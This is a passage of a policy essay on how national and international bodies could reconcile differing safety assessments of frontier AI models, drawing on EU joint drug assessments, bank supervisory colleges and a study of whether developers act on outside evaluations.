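National agencies have started to use the joint reports. In July, Ireland completed the first national assessment of a drug that had one, the gene therapy Itvisma. NCPE's *First National Assessment of a drug with an EU Joint Clinical Assessment* says the joint report gave the Irish assessors a broader evidence base and earlier information on how the drug compares with others. In Germany, the committee that decides on the added benefit of new drugs took the joint report on tovorafenib into its own procedure, as GBA's *Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln*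 announced. It is too early to tell whether countries now disagree less about the evidence, and they still want different things from it. *EU Joint Clinical Assessment in Oncology*, a review of the first 18 months, lists variation in the choice of comparators among its main themes.

The European model suits AI better than the IPCC's because it separates the measurement from the decision. A joint report would give Larch's test scores and the evidence on what gangs lack, and the company and the institute would each judge Larch's release by their own thresholds.

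But the European model also depends on a law that obliges drug companies to hand over their evidence, and on the companies' desire to be paid, which gives them a good reason to cooperate. Malmenas advises companies to start preparing their files at least 20 months before submission. AI assessors may get a model only weeks before its release, or not at all.

### Five candidates for AI

Several bodies could take on part of the work. The table compares them on the points that matter most for reconciliation.

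| | Mandate | Access to unpublished evidence | Speed | Independence | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Summarize research for governments | None of its own | Yearly, with shorter updates | Its experts control the text; AISI has hosted its secretariat | Describes the range of opinion |
| UN panel | Summarize research on risks and opportunities | None of its own | Yearly, with briefs in between | No government approval; four of 40 members work mainly for US technology companies | "Broad consensus", without numbers |
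| Network of AI institutes | Share and improve testing methods | Whatever each member can get | Occasional joint tests | All members are public bodies | No joint verdicts so far |
| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act | Legal power to demand it | Case by case | Part of the European Commission | Companies can go to court |
| Consortium proposed in 2023 | Coordinate and delegate evaluations | By agreement with developers | Untested | Developers would be members | Untested |

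The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel are the closest equivalents to the IPCC, though they lack its line-by-line approval. They can identify questions that assessors keep answering differently, such as whether short tasks make open-weight models look stronger than they are. But they work from published research, so they can't have CAISI rescore its July runs. AISI's role in the *International AI Safety Report* would also be awkward if the report had to judge between AISI and another assessor.

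The UN panel has more freedom and fewer rules than the IPCC. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed giving governments any such role. The founding resolution left the procedures open. In the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and approve reports. At the UN panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work this out. They could therefore adopt a rule on recording dissent, or later drop it, without waiting for 193 governments to agree.

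The network of AI institutes has the most relevant skills. According to the AI Security Institute, the network was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflects its focus on methods. Its members have already run joint tests, and two of them produced the joint assessment of Kimi K3. To reconcile assessments, the network would need a mandate to compare members' conclusions as well as their techniques, and some members may not want that.

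The EU AI Office has enforcement powers that the other candidates lack. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough, and have the Commission fine a developer that refuses. But these powers make the office a poor mediator, because a developer will say little about the weaknesses of its own tests to a body that can fine it. The office would be more useful as a source of evidence for someone else to reconcile.

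In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a body to bring developers and outside evaluators together. They thought that evaluators were too few, duplicated some work while neglecting other risks, and had trouble sharing what they learned. Four of the six outside evaluators on their September 2023 list had no publicly known partner among developers or governments.

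The consortium would decide which evaluations matter most, delegate them and accredit the evaluators. It would also simplify communication, because 20 organizations form 190 pairs that might need to exchange information, but with a central body each organization needs only one link. Accreditation could prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, provided they don't control it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who proposed the consortium, include people from Apollo Research and SaferAI, which might both have joined it. The Frontier Model Forum now brings developers together and the network does the same for government institutes, but neither is the proposed joint body.

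### Access and publication in late 2026

Any of these arrangements would have to cope with governments that limit access to models or keep findings to themselves. Both happened in 2026.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI typically tests such models before their public release. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until US authorities finished testing them, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which cites Politico. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic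 To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The administration has since backed down. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 report that American developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. By then the three models were publicly available, so AISI had lost its chance to find problems before their release. This could happen again, because AISI still can't compel a developer to share a model, and changing that would take legislation.

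The American center's silence is harder to interpret. In June, the Trump administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Yet in July the center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so the order may have applied only to American ones. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing, and that in November the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

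If the order did cover only American models, the public record is lopsided. Readers can check AISI's findings on Chinese models against those of a second government, but for the strongest American models, which are more capable than the Chinese ones, they have findings only from AISI, the developers and the evaluators that developers allow to test the models.

ABC News, citing two unnamed former government officials, also reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could turn out to be true. A well-funded center whose reports only the White House sees would help the president but not anyone comparing assessments.

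The reporting arrangement doesn't seem to have changed since, and the plan to move three senior officials to the White House would strengthen it. Publication has partly resumed. On November 24, the center released a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until February 22. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.) A common method would make the results of future uplift studies easier to compare, but the draft doesn't replace assessments of particular models.

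The rules for American testing are also secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In late November, intelligence chief Jay Clayton was about to become the office's interim head, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*.

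### Assessments that nobody can read

Suppose an American agency privately tells its government that Larch is "high risk", and those two words leak to a newspaper. AISI publishes a report that calls the risk "moderate". The agency may have studied state-backed teams while AISI studied gangs, or switched off safeguards that AISI left on. It may even have relied on AISI's scores and only described them with a stronger word. A reconciler who has only the two leaked words can't distinguish a real disagreement from any of these, or decide how much weight to give the American judgment, since the evidence for it might be excellent or nonexistent.

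Some findings have to stay secret from the public, at least for a time, but assessors can still share them with each other. Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem since the 2008 financial crisis. When a large bank operates in several countries, its supervisors meet in a "college" and share confidential information about it, and each keeps its own legal powers.

AI institutes could do the same in four steps:

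1. Each institute completes the fourteen-field record and deposits a dated copy with a neutral keeper before it sees anyone else's.
2. The institutes exchange records under a confidentiality agreement and look for the source of each difference.
3. If the records don't explain a difference, they run one common test with the same settings.
4. They publish a short statement that gives the model, the number of assessments, the points of agreement, the reason for each remaining difference and the type of information withheld.

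For Larch, the statement might read: "Three institutes assessed this model. Two rated the risk high and one rated it moderate. They used the same scores but disagree about whether gangs could collect ransoms. We have withheld the tasks and attack methods." Readers couldn't check this, but they would know that police records might settle the disagreement and that more testing won't.

Confidential sharing works only if governments let their institutes take part, and the September request suggests that the White House might not. A government could also use the process to delay a warning, though a deadline would help prevent this. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and institutes could agree to release a withheld finding after a similar period unless they renew the restriction and give a reason.

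### Do developers act on outside findings?

Reconciling assessments would be wasted effort if developers ignored the result. In November 2026, the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that developers respond to such evaluations. They extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations, dated March 2023 to August 2026.

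Most findings didn't call for a response. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might reveal a safety hazard as developers' own frameworks define it. Of these, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

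Governments did little more. The researchers found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is best read as an upper limit on how often developers did nothing, because a company that fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator counts as not having responded. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since announcing a fix reveals the flaw. But even if they had secretly dealt with half of the 154 cases, 43% of the significant findings would have had no response. The difference between a secret fix and no fix also matters to other assessors, who need to know whether a finding still applies to the current version.

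A developer might also have judged that a finding was wrong, but nobody would know, because present rules don't require the developer to say so. Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and conclude that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A modest first step would be to require developers to answer each significant finding within, say, 30 days with "fixed", "disputed" or "accepted as a risk", and to give a reason. Disputed findings would go straight to the reconciler. The format could follow the published exchange of comments over tovorafenib.

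### A division of labor, and the objections to it

None of the five candidates could do all of the reconciling, but together they could do most of it. The network of AI institutes could compare assessments of individual models. Two institutes would write each comparison, as Ireland and Germany did for tovorafenib, and at least one should be from outside the developer's home country. The EU AI Office could use its legal powers to obtain missing information about models on the European market. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* could use the comparisons each year to explain which disagreements remain. Governments and developers would still make their own decisions.

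Speed is the first worry, since developers release new models every few weeks and a panel may take a year. The IPCC's procedure would be too slow for individual models, and so would even the Commission's 40-day check. But AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. It was short and left many fields blank, which is acceptable for a first version if the institutes fill them in later. A yearly panel can concentrate on questions that outlast any one model, such as how well practice break-ins predict real ones.

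Others fear that **government approval politicizes** the findings. The removal of charts in Berlin supports this fear, and a government that wants its own companies to do well has a direct interest in how a comparison turns out. The European model reduces the temptation to interfere, because a state that dislikes a finding can add a dissent and remains free to decide for itself. IPCC authors can also refuse unsupported wording, which is a useful protection. A network of government institutes would need both rules, and would need to publish each institute's original assessment beside the joint text so that anyone could see what had changed.

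Excluding governments carries the opposite danger. Oweke thinks complete isolation from them can make scientific findings useless to policymakers. Governments can have a stake in the answers without having to approve them. They can choose the questions, as EU states do when they list the comparisons they need. They could also promise to reply publicly to a joint statement, as developers would.

**Conflicts of interest** are hard to avoid in a field where companies employ many of the experts and supply much of the evidence. Four members of the UN panel work mainly for large US technology companies, and Oweke doubts that the panel can shield itself from the industry's influence. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave a panel that understood the models less well. A better rule would let such people explain evidence but not write or approve findings about their employer or its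 competitors. According to Barbuto, the EU's drug assessors check declarations of interest before choosing patients and clinicians as advisers. The consortium has a more serious problem than either body, because the companies under assessment would help run it. It could still collect data and organize common tests, but it shouldn't write the conclusions.

The strongest objection is that **a single authoritative body would end useful rivalry**. If two agencies review a drug for all 27 EU countries, an error that other agencies would have caught can spread to every country. The EU accepts this risk to save work, and limits it by letting the other states comment on the draft. AI has far fewer assessors and their methods are much less settled, so a single body would save less work and the loss of rivalry would matter more.

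For that reason, the network should compare assessments without replacing them. Each institute would test the model its own way, deposit its record before the comparison starts, and could still publish a different conclusion afterwards. Funders could pay for at least one assessment that doesn't use the common tests. The reconcilers themselves should do only the testing they need to explain a difference, because if they had their own score to defend, they would become another party to the dispute.
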